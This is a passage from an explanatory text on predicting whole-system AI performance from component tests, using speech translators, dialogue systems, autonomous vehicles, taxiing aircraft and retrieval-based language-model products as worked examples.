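To find the figure of 40 per cent, the tester has to run the recogniser, collect its faulty transcripts and give them to the translator. Typing in artificial mistakes may not give the same answer. The tester needs about 2,000 recordings to collect 100 faulty transcripts, but the estimate can be rough. If the true figure is 30 or 50 per cent instead of 40, the result for the first two stages changes by only half a percentage point, because so few transcripts are faulty.

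Each refinement of the prediction needs its own measurement:

| What the tester knows | Predicted success rate of the device |
|---|---|
| The three separate rates, if success needs all three modules | 0.75 to 0.90 |
| Also that the modules fail independently | about 0.77 |
| The translator's rates on the recogniser's correct and faulty transcripts, and the synthesiser's overall rate on the resulting texts | 0.775 to 0.875 |
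| Also that the synthesiser does equally well on correct and incorrect translations | about 0.79 |

The range in the third row comes from applying the two limits again, to a first stage with a rate of 0.875 and a second with a rate of 0.90. The tester could replace this range with a single figure by measuring how often the synthesiser succeeds on the correct translations. But this means running all three modules in sequence on the same sentences, which is almost an end-to-end test. The calculation saves work mainly when the tester can reuse the measurements, for example to predict the effect of changing the synthesiser.

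### Long chains

The product rule gives discouraging results for long tasks. If a system must complete 100 independent steps, each with a 99 per cent chance of success, it completes all of them with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If a task has 100 independent steps that must all succeed, a system needs a success rate of about 99.9 per cent per step to finish the task 90 per cent of the time. The prediction is very sensitive to errors in the measured rate. If the true rate is 99.5 per cent, the system finishes 61 per cent of the time, but at 98 per cent it finishes only 13 per cent of the time. A tester who sees two failures in 200 trials of a step can't confidently tell these two rates apart.

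The rule treats every error as final, whereas many systems can notice a mistake and fix it. Suppose the system repairs a share r of its errors before they do any harm. The chance of getting through a step is then p + (1 − p)r, and the chance of getting through n steps is

P = [p + (1 − p)r]ⁿ.

If a system has a 99 per cent chance of getting each of 100 steps right, repairing half its errors raises the chance of completing the task without an unrepaired error from 37 to 61 per cent, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 90 per cent. A forecast for a long task therefore depends as much on the repair rate as on the error rate. A tester can measure the repair rate by inserting mistakes at known steps and counting how many the system fixes, provided that it fixes inserted mistakes about as often as its own. The calculation also assumes that repairs take no time. Under a time limit, a system that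 keeps returning to earlier steps may not finish.

### Parts in parallel

Engineers can add a second part that does the same job as the first. If the system succeeds whenever at least one of them does, and they fail independently, it fails only when all of them fail:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If two recognisers each have a success rate of 0.95 and fail independently, the probability that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.9975. Without independence, it could be anywhere between 0.95 and 1. If both recognisers fail on the same noisy recordings, it stays at 0.95.

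The formula also assumes that the system can identify the correct output. When two recognisers disagree, their disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. With three, the system can take a majority vote, which succeeds if at least two are correct. For three independent recognisers with success rates of 0.95, the probability of this is 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 + 0.95³ ≈ 0.993, slightly lower than for two recognisers with a perfect judge.

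A system can also use the same part repeatedly. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) studied an experimental Boeing system that steers an airplane along a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates the plane's position and heading from camera images. They added a check that examines activations in three of the network's layers for patterns associated with large errors. If an image fails the check, the system takes another but stops trying after a fixed number of failures in a row.

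Of 11,108 test images, 82.1 per cent passed. If each new image has the same independent chance of passing, the probability that three in a row fail is 0.179³, or about 0.6 per cent. For ten in a row, the limit in one of the models, it is about three in 100 million. These figures are valid only if failures are independent, but a dirty lens or low sun could spoil all ten images, since the system takes them within a short time.

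The network also misreads some images that pass the check. It put the heading in the correct one of three categories for 70 per cent of all images and 76 per cent of those that passed. For position, with five categories, the figures were 62 and 66 per cent. The check therefore makes the readings somewhat more accurate, but a system that almost always gets an image that passes can still often steer by a wrong reading.

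### The weakest part

Sometimes the whole is exactly as good as its worst part:

P = min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ).

One rule is to take the lowest component figure as the figure for the whole. For success rates in series, this gives the upper limit found above, which is correct only if the failures overlap completely. The rule is much more reliable for capacities. If the recogniser can process 40 sentences a minute, the translator 60 and the synthesiser 25, and all three work at once on a steady stream of speech, the device delivers 25 sentences a minute, and a faster translator would make no difference.

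Delays in the same device follow a different rule: they add up. If one sentence takes 0.4 seconds in the recogniser, 0.3 in the translator and 0.5 in the synthesiser, it comes out after 1.2 seconds. Here a faster translator does shorten the total delay. A tester therefore needs to choose a rule for each property being predicted, even when the parts stay the same.

### Weighted sums

The delay is a simple case of a weighted sum, in which each part's figure counts in proportion to a weight:

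S = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ.

Every weight is 1 for delays, but for most scores somebody has to choose the weights, usually so that they add up to 1 and S is an average. The rule assumes that an extra point on one part adds the same amount to S whatever the other parts score, so a high score on one part can always make up for a low score on another.

That assumption is false for parts in series. The plain average of the three rates in the speech translator is 0.917, but the device could reach 0.90 at best. This upper limit is the lowest of the three rates, and an average can't be lower than its smallest entry, so the average for parts in series is never below the limit.

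Researchers use weighted sums to rate general ability. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a score for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with a person's breadth of ability. It combines scores for ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning, reading and writing, and processing speed. These scores measure performance on tasks, so the total is an external evaluation, but combining them raises the same problem as combining figures for internal components.

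Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scores 90 per cent on speed and zero on long-term storage earns nine points for its speed, even though it can't build on anything it experiences. A slow system can still learn over time. Reynolds regards intelligence as a "homeostatic property cluster", a set of abilities and the mechanisms that hold them together when something disturbs them. On this view, an ability should count for more if the others depend on it.

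He suggests starting with the weights

wᵢ = λgᵢ + μsᵢ, with λ + μ = 1 and λ between 0.6 and 0.9.

The term gᵢ comes from studies of human intelligence and reflects how closely scores on an ability correlate with general intelligence in people. The other term, sᵢ, is a judgement about how many other abilities build on this one. Each set of values adds up to 1. In his illustrative version, reasoning gets 14 per cent of the weight, speed 6 per cent and long-term storage 7 per cent. A system with no long-term storage then loses only seven points, compared with ten under equal weights, although he wanted to penalise this failing more. This is partly because gᵢ is based on data from people, who all have some long-term memory.

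As an optional later step, Reynolds proposes to find out by ablation how much the abilities depend on one another. A researcher would degrade one ability, for example by adding noise to the system's memory, and measure the average fall in the other scores, divided by the size of the original damage. If reasoning falls by 50 points and the other scores fall by 20 on average, the impact of reasoning is 20/50 = 0.4. In a second kind of experiment, the researcher would improve an ability and measure how much more stable the whole system becomes. The new weights would be

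wᵢ = αgᵢ + βsᵢ + γhᵢ,

where α, β and γ add up to 1 and hᵢ is the measured gain in stability. The impact figure from the ablations has no term of its own in this formula, so it remains unclear how it would enter the score. Reynolds has not carried out either kind of experiment.

Ablation can also give the wrong weights. Switching off any one of the three modules in the speech translator reduces its success rate to zero, so ablation weights them equally, which again gives the impossible average of 0.917. Ablation measures the effect of removing a module entirely, but predicting the effect of an upgrade requires knowing how the system's success rate changes when a module gets slightly better.

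Reynolds takes the geometric mean (the cube root of the product) of three measures of stability: whether the profile of abilities keeps its shape under changed conditions, whether the system retains what it has learned, and whether it corrects its errors. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give about 0.545, compared with an ordinary average of 0.667 and a minimum of 0.2. A low score therefore lowers the result more than it would in an ordinary average, but high scores still partly offset it. Reynolds predicts that, of two systems with equal ability scores, the more stable one will perform better in use. He accepts that it would count against his account if stability added nothing to the forecast. Nobody has yet tested this prediction.

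A sum also leaves out how well the parts work together. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, gives the example of automating a customer service job that requires both perception and language. One system may be impressive at perception and another at language without anyone being able to build both abilities into one system. He suggests modelling the interactions between abilities as positive where the abilities help each other and negative where combining them causes a loss. A formula could include these interactions by adding a term vᵢⱼaᵢaⱼ for each pair of abilities. With ten abilities, somebody would have to estimate vᵢⱼ for 45 pairs, and Brundage leaves that work to future research.

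### Regression on measured systems

Researchers can estimate the weights from systems they have already measured as a whole, instead of choosing them by judgement. Regression finds the weights that bring the combined figures as close as possible to the measured results.

An early example in AI is *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997), a method for evaluating computer systems that hold spoken conversations. It started from an earlier comparison of two systems that gave train times. System A asked the caller to confirm each detail, while system B included what it had understood in its next question ("At which time do you want to leave from Merano to Milano?"). System A completed more requests, but its conversations were about twice as long. The researchers who made that comparison had no way to tell whether success or length mattered more.

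PARADISE takes user satisfaction as the result to predict. It measures success with the statistic κ (kappa), which compares the details exchanged in the conversation with those the caller was supposed to obtain or give:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)),

where P(A) is the share of details that agree and P(E) is the share that would agree by chance. If 79.5 per cent agree and chance alone would produce 7.9 per cent, κ is 0.777. The method also counts costs, such as the number of utterances and the number spent repairing misunderstandings. It then combines the figures as

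Performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ),

where each cᵢ is a cost and N puts all the figures on a common scale by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the values vary. A conversation of 23 utterances, when the average is 38.6 and the standard deviation 18.9, gets −0.83.

To illustrate the method, Walker and colleagues invented results for 16 users, eight for each system, and ran a regression on their satisfaction ratings. It gave

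Performance = 0.40 × N(κ) − 0.78 × N(repairs).

The number of utterances dropped out, partly because it correlated at 0.91 with the number of repairs and so added little. The two remaining figures accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in satisfaction. System B scored higher on average, at 0.44 against −0.44 for A, although A had the higher κ. A difference this large could have arisen by chance about 7 per cent of the time. The data are invented, so the 92 per cent is not evidence that the method predicts satisfaction with real systems.

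Walker and colleagues also applied the weights to parts of a conversation. The formula gave −0.28 for A and 0.45 for B on the exchanges in which the systems corrected a wrong departure city, which suggests that a designer should use B's way of correcting mistakes. This assumes that whatever makes callers satisfied with a whole conversation also makes a part of it good, an assumption Walker and colleagues say researchers should test.

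Most of the figures in PARADISE describe the conversation rather than the machine's modules, but the same procedure works for component figures such as the recogniser's word error rate. Researchers don't have to know in advance how the parts interact, and once they have the weights, they can predict satisfaction without asking more users. But the formula assumes that success and costs contribute separately and add up. Walker and colleagues thought this plausible for their measures, though they said that other data might require interaction terms or a transformation.

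One useful transformation is the logarithm, which turns a product into a sum. For devices like the speech translator, a researcher could fit

ln P = b₀ + b₁ ln p₁ + b₂ ln p₂ + b₃ ln p₃.

If the modules are in series and fail independently, b₀ should be close to 0 and the other three numbers close to 1, so the regression tests the product rule. It needs data from many complete devices, because a formula with four adjustable numbers can usually fit any four devices perfectly, even if it would predict a fifth very badly.

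Weights from one set of systems may not suit another. Walker and colleagues warned against applying their formula to other systems or tasks until researchers had repeated the exercise on many of them. According to the review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), PARADISE remained a common baseline, but researchers now use it much less in practice because it cannot effectively assess more complex chatbots.

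### From a detector's mistakes to the risk of an accident

If engineers know exactly how the rest of a system reacts to a part's output, they can calculate the effect of the part's mistakes without fitting a model to data from complete systems. This is useful for self-driving cars, where a score for perception alone leaves out what the car does next. *EPSM* (2025), for example, combines safety scores for object and lane detection into one metric, but states that the metric cannot guarantee the vehicle's safety.

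Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, included the car's controller in the calculation. They began with a confusion matrix, a table of how often a detector gives each answer for each kind of object. In their example, a car approaches a stretch of pavement that contains a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. They assumed the following probabilities:

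| Detector's answer | Pedestrian present | Other object present | Nothing present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Other object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Nothing | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

The road is a row of 65 cells, and the pavement is beside cell 57. The car must stop in cell 56 if there is a pedestrian, and must not stop there otherwise. At each step, the car moves forward by as many cells as its speed and can then change its speed by at most one. The controller acts on the detector's latest report. If the detector reports a pedestrian, the controller follows a plan to stop the car in cell 56. If it reports another object, the controller slows the car to a speed of 1 and keeps it moving, and if it reports an empty pavement, the controller speeds the car up to its maximum.

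The calculation treats each combination of position and speed as a state. For each state and each possible answer, the controller's rules determine the next state. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ is therefore the sum

Pr(s, s′) = Σ C(y, x),

where x is what is really on the pavement, C(y, x) is the table's probability of the answer y, and the sum covers all answers that make the controller move the car from s to s′. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the chances of what comes next depend only on the present state. The probability of a whole journey is the product of its steps. Adding up the journeys that meet the requirement gives the probability that the car meets it, and existing software can do this for very large chains.

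One case is simple enough to work out by hand. A car starts at speed 10 with a pedestrian on the pavement. To stop in cell 56, it must slow down at every step, covering 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells. The first nine answers can be "pedestrian" or "other object", since both make the car slow down, and together they have a probability of 12/15. The tenth must be "pedestrian", because only that answer brings the car to a complete stop. The probability of stopping correctly is

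(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.09.

A detector that recognises a pedestrian two times in three gives this car a 9 per cent chance of stopping where it should. (The paper prints 0.895, which is ten times too high.) Requiring ten correct answers in a row would have given (10/15)¹⁰, or less than 2 per cent. The car's chance is higher because the controller makes one kind of mistake harmless until the last step, which cannot be seen from the detector's accuracy alone.

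The same detector is less dangerous at lower speeds. The car checks the pavement more times and can recover from a mistake, since only several errors in a row would make it go much too fast. Badithela and colleagues also varied the detector's recall (the share of pedestrians it finds) and its precision (the share of its pedestrian detections that are correct). Higher recall with lower precision made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also more likely to stop when there was no pedestrian. No detector setting that maximises only one of these figures satisfies both requirements.

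The calculation treats the detector's answers at successive steps as independent, although a person in dark clothes who is hard to recognise at one moment will probably be hard to recognise at the next. In the extreme case, where the detector gives the same answer about a particular pedestrian every time, the fast car would stop correctly with probability 10/15, or 67 per cent, instead of 9 per cent. A slow car, however, could no longer recover from a wrong first answer. The table also gives the same probabilities at every distance. A later paper, *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2023), introduced separate tables for different distances, and tables that record only facts relevant to the car's decision, which can leave out the number of pedestrians in a group if the car has to stop for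 them anyway.

Păsăreanu and colleagues used the same approach for the Boeing taxiing system, with tables from the 11,108 real images. When the plane was heading straight, for example, the network recognised this in 4,748 of 7,035 images, or 67.5 per cent. They replaced the camera and the network with these probabilities, added simple models of the controller and the plane's movement, and calculated the chance that the plane would go more than 8 metres from the centre line or turn more than 35 degrees. Adding the check on the network's activations lowered the calculated risk. Unlike the tables, this check needs access to the network's internals.

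Even 11,108 images leave some uncertainty. In 2,101 images of a plane heading to one side, the network never reported that the plane was heading to the other. By the rule for tests without a failure, the true rate of this mistake could be as high as 3/2,101, or about 0.14 per cent. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals to allow for limited data, but left out mistakes that had not occurred in the images, which they mention formal proofs about the network could rule out. Calculating the intervals was also slow, and covered at most four steps of taxiing within two hours.

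Păsăreanu and colleagues' results hold only if the images the system sees in use come from the same source as the test images, with the same mixture of light and weather. They also treated errors in position and heading as independent, to keep the model simple. They left validating their models with hardware simulations to future work, so nobody has yet compared the predicted risks with how the plane behaves.

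## Do tests of separate modules predict how the full system performs?

A tester can use the product rule and its variants to calculate how well a system should perform if its modules fail independently, or if one module makes up for another's mistakes. To check the calculation, the tester has to test the modules, predict the system's result, and then test the whole system on the same kind of task. Evaluators have often tested both the modules and the system but seldom predicted the system's result before testing it, so most of the evidence comes from comparing module scores with system scores afterwards.

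### NIST's SCORE framework

*Applying the System Component and Operationally Relevant Evaluation (SCORE) Framework* (Schlenoff, 2010) describes how NIST tested military technologies still under development. SCORE's premise is that getting a true picture of a system in the field requires testing its components, its capabilities and the whole system, and doing some of this in realistic surroundings. A capability is a single function that matters to the user, such as sending a picture to another soldier, and it may depend on several components. Testers measure technical performance at all three levels, and for capabilities and whole systems they also ask users how valuable the technology was to them.

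By 2010, NIST had used SCORE in ten evaluations for two programmes of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Six were for ASSIST, in which soldiers wore cameras, microphones and other sensors to help them remember and report what happened on a mission. NIST began with "elemental" tests, which isolate a component and vary the conditions. To test how well the sensors located gunfire, for example, it set up firing lines at about 50, 100, 200 and 300 metres and varied the walls between the shooter and the sensors. It then ran missions of 10 to 15 minutes that relied heavily on one capability, such as matching faces at a checkpoint. In longer exercises, soldiers patrolled a village, and an intelligence officer then gathered data for a report on it.

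One ASSIST test involved three modules that work in sequence to translate Arabic signs. A detector finds the text in a photograph, a character reader turns it into Arabic letters, and a translator produces the English. NIST gave the detector photographs of three signs, taken from known angles and distances. It gave the character reader the regions that the detector had extracted, along with separate pictures of text in fonts and sizes that the character reader could handle. The translator received Arabic words and sentences in the format that suited it best, so it was never tested on the character reader's mistakes. Such tests can expose a weak module, but predicting how the whole chain performs also requires the translator's success rate on faulty text, which these tests don't measure.

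Schlenoff writes that SCORE, a method for collecting results at several levels, combines its tests into "an extensive picture" of a system, but he gives no rule for turning component results into a system result. He also reports no scores from either programme, and his article leaves open whether results at the lower levels could have predicted those at the higher ones.

### Replacing a module's input with a perfect one

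The other four evaluations were for TRANSTAC, a programme to build speech translators for soldiers. *Performance Evaluation of Speech Translation Systems* (Weiss, Schlenoff and colleagues, 2008) describes the one in July 2007. Five teams had built devices that translated between English and Iraqi Arabic. Each device had a recogniser, a translator and a synthesiser. Marines and Iraqi Arabic speakers used the devices to act out scenes, such as a search at a vehicle checkpoint. They had ten minutes for each scene, and judges counted the pieces of information that got across.

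NIST also tested the devices on recorded speech, which let it assess the translator separately from the recogniser (Schlenoff, Scott and Balakirsky, 2011, in *Performance Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*). Each device first received the audio and translated its own recogniser's transcript. It then received an accurate transcript of the same speech, as if its recogniser were perfect.

Suppose 60 of 100 translations are adequate when the device starts from audio, and 80 when it starts from accurate transcripts. The recogniser's mistakes then reduce the number of adequate translations by 20. Improving only the recogniser could raise the result to 80 at most. This limit holds even if the modules don't fail independently, as long as the translator does no better overall with faulty transcripts than with correct ones.

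Restrictions on the data prevented NIST from publishing detailed results, but Weiss and colleagues reported that the devices generally performed better in the field than in the laboratory, although NIST had designed the laboratory test to show them at their best. The speakers in the laboratory sat at a table in a quiet room, while the Marines in the field carried the devices in backpacks and there was background noise.

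Weiss and colleagues suggest that the speakers were more engaged in the field, and that the noise there may have led them to speak more clearly. The procedure also differed. Most of the Arabic speakers available in the United States know some English, so in the laboratory NIST played white noise into their headphones whenever someone spoke English. It could not do this in the field, so some speakers there may have understood the Marines directly and answered without needing the translation.

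Practice also affected performance. NIST tested one device first and then again several days later, and it did better on the repeated scenes. A forecast based on recorded speech would have missed this improvement, because recordings don't adapt to the device as people do.

Kumar, Post and colleagues (2014) published figures for a similar comparison, using Spanish telephone conversations translated into English text. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how many words and short word sequences a translation shares with reference translations. The score was 31 per cent on the speech recogniser's transcripts, which had a word error rate of 40 per cent, and 63 per cent on accurate transcripts, so a perfect recogniser would have about doubled the score.

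The two module figures would not have been enough to predict the 31 per cent. If the score had fallen in proportion to the word errors, it would have dropped from 63 to about 38 per cent. One likely reason for the larger drop is that a single wrong word spoils every sequence that contains it.

### A recogniser with more errors can give better understanding

Speech researchers widely assumed that fewer word errors would lead to better understanding if the module that interprets the words stayed the same. Wang, Acero and Chelba (2003) tested this with spoken requests for travel information in *Is Word Error Rate a Good Indicator for Spoken Language Understanding Accuracy*. Their program had to identify which of six tasks the speaker wanted, such as finding a flight, and fill in "slots", such as the departure city.

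They changed the recogniser's language model, which estimates how likely different word sequences are. The usual choice was a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, and they trained one on 5,798 sentences. The alternative was the understanding module's own grammar, which represents a request as a command followed by slots, each surrounded by typical words, such as "from" before a departure city. They trained the grammar on only about 1,700 sentences, but people had labelled each one with its meaning.

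Wang and colleagues ran both language models in a commercial recogniser, and then in a slower research recogniser with an acoustic model trained on travel requests. The results for 469 test sentences were as follows:

| Recogniser | Language model | Word error rate | Task errors | Slot errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Trigram | 8.2% | 7.9% | 11.6% |
| Commercial | Grammar | 12.0% | 5.6% | 9.8% |
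| Research | Trigram | 6.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Research | Grammar | 7.6% | 3.8% | 8.8% |
| None (accurate transcript) | None | 0% | 2.3% | 5.1% |

In the commercial recogniser, the grammar raised the word error rate by 46 per cent but reduced task errors by 29 per cent and slot errors by 15.5 per cent. (The paper's text gives 17 per cent for slot errors, but its table gives 15.5.) Choosing the language model with the lower word error rate would therefore have led to more task and slot errors.

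The grammar's mistakes tended to fall on words that didn't matter. It turned "a flight that flies from Memphis" into "a flight the flights from Memphis", which left the departure city intact. The trigram model turned "Alaska airlines" into "last the airlines", losing the airline's name. But the grammar also made some mistakes that mattered, such as turning "New York City area" into "New York City Arizona", after which the program filled a slot with Arizona.

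The word error rate still ranked the recognisers correctly when the language model stayed the same. With either language model, moving from the commercial to the research recogniser lowered the word error rate, the task errors and the slot errors. The same happened with another version of the grammar that Wang and colleagues tried. The word error rate failed when a new language model changed which words the recogniser got wrong.

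These percentages are based on small counts. With the commercial recogniser, task errors occurred in about 37 sentences in one case and 26 in the other, and Wang and colleagues gave no margins of error. The grammar was also far too slow to use, a problem that neither the word error rate nor the understanding scores would reveal. The research recogniser needed about 1,200 times the length of the recording, or 100 minutes for five seconds of speech.

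In 2021, Kim, Arora and colleagues at Facebook were still raising the same problem in *Semantic Distance*. They pointed out that word error rate measures whether the words are literally correct, whereas later modules usually need the meaning to be correct. They proposed a measure of the recogniser's accuracy that takes meaning into account.

### Eight systems for booking travel

A larger comparison came from the DARPA Communicator programme, for which eight research groups built telephone systems that helped callers plan trips. *Effects of Speech Recognition Accuracy on the Performance of DARPA Communicator* (Sanders and Le, 2004) compared each call's word error rate with whether the caller completed the task, using 533 calls from 2000 and just over 1,200 from 2001.

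Calls with fewer speech recognition errors were more likely to succeed. In 2001, the average word error rate was 18.5 per cent in completed calls and 34.7 per cent in failed ones. The completion rate was about 6.7 percentage points lower for each additional 10 points of word error rate. This decline was roughly linear, although Sanders and Le had expected performance to collapse above some error rate. However, the word error rate accounted for only 11 per cent of the variation in whether individual calls succeeded.

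That 11 per cent makes the word error rate look less useful than it is, because a single call can only succeed or fail. Suppose half the calls have clear sound and succeed 90 per cent of the time, while the other half are noisy and succeed 70 per cent of the time. Knowing which calls are noisy is enough to predict both success rates exactly, but it explains only about 6 per cent of the variation between individual calls. A measure can therefore help predict how often a system succeeds even if it is little help in predicting the result of the next call.

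Sanders and Le found stronger evidence of what the word error rate leaves out by comparing the systems with recognition held constant. They selected calls from each of the eight systems so that each system's average word error rate was about 21 per cent. If completion depended only on recognition, the systems would have had about the same completion rate. Most systems' completion rates still differed by more than chance would explain, according to a rough estimate. Sanders and Le thought the remaining differences depended on things such as how well a system understood requests and repaired misunderstandings, for which they had no measures.

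The relation between word error rate and call completion also changed from one year to the next. A 10-point increase in word error rate was associated with a 9.1-point drop in completion in 2000, but only a 6.7-point drop in 2001. At the same word error rate, the 2001 systems completed more calls. Sanders and Le credit the research groups with finding better ways to work around recognition errors. A formula fitted to the 2000 calls would therefore have underestimated completion in 2001, even with an accurate word error rate for each new recogniser.

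To improve the component measure, they also calculated an error rate that gave extra weight to keywords such as airline names, dates and numbers, where mistakes seem more serious. It predicted success no better than the ordinary rate. Callers usually noticed a wrong date or city and corrected it, and the correction was more likely to work if the recogniser was accurate on all words. Wang and colleagues' program interpreted single sentences and gave the speaker no chance to correct it, which may be why the location of the errors mattered so much more there.

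A regression accounted for 23 per cent of the variation in success using three predictors: the word error rate, whether callers said the system had behaved as they expected, and whether they said they would like to use it regularly. Callers answered these two questions after the call, when they already knew how it had gone. The improvement from 11 to 23 per cent may therefore help explain success, but the answers could not be used to forecast it.

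The word error rate had a different relation to satisfaction. In 2001, callers' willingness to use a system regularly hardly changed until the word error rate exceeded about 35 per cent. This willingness was also lower than in 2000 for calls with error rates of up to 30 per cent, although the systems had improved. However, the 2001 callers were frequent travellers who each used one system repeatedly, whereas the 2000 callers tried each system once.

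### Testing face identification only on detected faces

Barocas and colleagues warned that a test of face identification that uses only detected faces misses the detector's failures. Such a test can also hide a difference between groups of people. Suppose a camera photographs 1,000 people from each of two groups, and the identifier correctly names 95 per cent of the detected faces in each. The test would show no difference between the groups, even if the detector had found 990 faces in group A and only 900 in group B.

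When tested only on detected faces, the identifier correctly names 95 per cent of people in each group. But the full system correctly names about 94 per cent of the people in group A and 85.5 per cent of those in group B. Someone who looked only at the identifier's score would wrongly conclude that the system works equally well for both groups.

Testing a module on the output of the module before it can make an improvement look like a setback. The faces that a weak detector finds are likely to be the easier ones, in good light and turned towards the camera. Suppose the old detector finds 90 of 100 faces and the identifier names 86 of them, a success rate of 95.6 per cent. A new detector finds 98, including some in shadow, and the identifier names 90. The identifier has not changed. Its success rate has fallen to 91.8 per cent, but the full system now identifies 90 people instead of 86.

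According to Barocas and colleagues, NIST recommends reporting differences between groups for every component of a face-recognition system and for any other system it depends on. They consider whole-system tests better for finding differences that will directly harm people, and component tests better for finding the causes of those differences. In the example with two groups, evaluators can find the gap by testing the full system and then trace it to the detector by testing that component separately.

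### Detecting a pedestrian in time to stop

A detector's score may omit something that a vehicle's braking depends on. NIST tested pedestrian detection on robotic vehicles for the US Army Research Laboratory (Schlenoff et al., 2011). The vehicles travelled at 15 or 30 kilometres an hour past walking people, mannequins and other objects. Radio tags recorded everyone's position to within about 20 centimetres on average.

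Each time a detection program reported a person, NIST checked whether the object there was a person or mannequin, some other known object, or nothing it could identify. Counting these cases gives the numbers of correct and false detections. NIST also recorded where the vehicle and the detected object were at the first detection.

How far away a detector first finds pedestrians can matter more than how many it finds. Suppose a vehicle takes half a second to react and then slows by 4 metres per second every second. It needs about 13 metres to stop from 30 kilometres an hour, but only about 4 metres from 15. A detector that first finds every pedestrian at 10 metres has a perfect detection rate, but the vehicle will stop in time only at the lower speed. At the higher speed, it will hit a stationary pedestrian.

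An engineer who knows the distance, the speed and the brakes can predict this result without running the whole vehicle. The detection rate alone would not be enough, which is why Badithela and colleagues included the car's controller in their calculation.

### Dividing the credit between modules

Developers who have improved several modules may want to know how much each one contributed. As with the speech translator, ablation would give equal credit to every module the system needs. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, instead averages a module's contribution over all the orders in which developers could have added the improvements.

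For two improvements A and B, let v be the system's gain over the original version. A's Shapley value is

φ(A) = ½ × v(A) + ½ × [v(A and B) − v(B)].

The first half of the formula covers the gain from adding A to the original system, and the second half covers the gain from adding A when B is already there. Swapping the letters gives the value for B, and the two values always add up to the total gain.

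Wang and colleagues' results provide a small example. Let A be the change from the trigram model to the grammar, and let B be the change from the commercial recogniser to the research one, including its acoustic model. The original system had 11.6 per cent slot errors. The grammar alone reduced them by 1.8 points, the research recogniser alone by 2.6, and both together by 2.8. The Shapley values are therefore

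φ(A) = ½ × 1.8 + ½ × (2.8 − 2.6) = 1.0

φ(B) = ½ × 2.6 + ½ × (2.8 − 1.8) = 1.8.

The grammar alone reduced task errors by 2.3 points, the research recogniser alone by 1.1, and both together by 4.1. The Shapley values for this reduction are 2.65 for the grammar and 1.45 for the research recogniser. The grammar thus gets the larger share of the credit for identifying tasks but the smaller share for filling slots, so a module's value depends on which of the system's functions is measured.

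A simple forecast is that the gains from separate improvements add up. Based on the same figures, the forecast for slots is a reduction of 1.8 + 2.6 = 4.4 points, far more than the actual 2.8. The two improvements apparently fixed many of the same errors. For tasks, the forecast is 3.4 points and the actual reduction was 4.1. The difference is about three sentences, so it may be due to chance.

Shapley values cannot replace this kind of forecast. To calculate them, a developer must have measured the system with every combination of improvements, including the full set. Two improvements require four versions, and ten require 1,024. Researchers can estimate the values from a sample of the combinations, but the estimates still describe how much each module contributed to the systems tested. A different translator or a harder set of sentences could change every value.

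### Systems built from language models

Many AI products combine a language model with other modules, such as a document retriever, filters that block unwanted text, and tools the model can use. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), guidance from Singapore's AI safety institute, warns that a model with excellent benchmark scores may still fail once a developer embeds it in such a system. The guidance recommends testing the complete product under realistic conditions, with the same tools and filters its users will have.

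In the guidance, component tests come later, to help find out why a product performs badly. For example, a system may leak private data while using a tool or when writing its answer. The developer needs to know which to decide whether to fix the tool's safeguards, the output filter or the model's instructions. Singapore AISI gives no measurements of how well component scores predict the product's performance.

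Suppose a system looks up documents before answering, and its retriever finds the right document for 80 of 100 questions. The model answers 72 of those 80 correctly (90 per cent) and 6 of the other 20 (30 per cent) from what it learned in training, so the system gets 78 questions right. If a better retriever finds the right document for 90 questions and these rates stay the same, the system should get 81 + 3 = 84 right. This prediction could be wrong because the rates may change with the retriever.

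But the documents that the old retriever missed may be unusually long or technical. If the model can use only half of the ten new ones, it answers 72 questions correctly with the original documents, 5 with the new ones and 3 without a document, for a total of 80. The retriever has improved by ten points, but the system has improved by only two instead of the expected six. To predict this result, the developer has to test the model on the documents that only the new retriever finds.

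Scores for an AI agent's individual steps, such as searching for a file and then editing it, can also mislead. Singapore AISI considers it reasonable to measure how often an agent follows the expected order of steps if its developers have fixed that order. But an agent that chooses its own steps may score low on this measure and still reach the goal by another route. For such agents, the guidance suggests checking results along the way, such as whether the file now contains the right changes.

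Goodwin and Caceres (2022), in *System Analysis for Responsible Design of Modern AI/ML Systems*, also recommend starting with the full system. They would first measure the performance its operator experiences, then trace the result back to the components. They want developers to determine early how many false alarms and missed detections the operator can tolerate, and how such mistakes would harm the people affected. Their advice draws on their experience with systems in use, and they present no data on whether component scores would have predicted those mistakes.

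### From component measures to harm

Predicting harm to people also requires connecting a system's errors with what happens to its users. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of this connection in their paper *Measuring What Matters: Connecting AI Ethics Evaluations to System Attributes, Hazards, and Harms* (not to be confused with Bean and colleagues' similarly titled review of benchmarks). They collected 791 measures of ethical properties such as fairness, privacy and transparency from 257 computing papers. Their main search covered papers published from January 2017 to August 2023.

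They use "component" broadly, for a system's data, model, outputs and interaction with users. They found that 57.3 per cent of the measures assess the model, 42.6 per cent the outputs and 25.4 per cent the interaction with users, with some measures applying to more than one component. They found no case in which researchers had empirically traced a component measure to harm that users later experienced.

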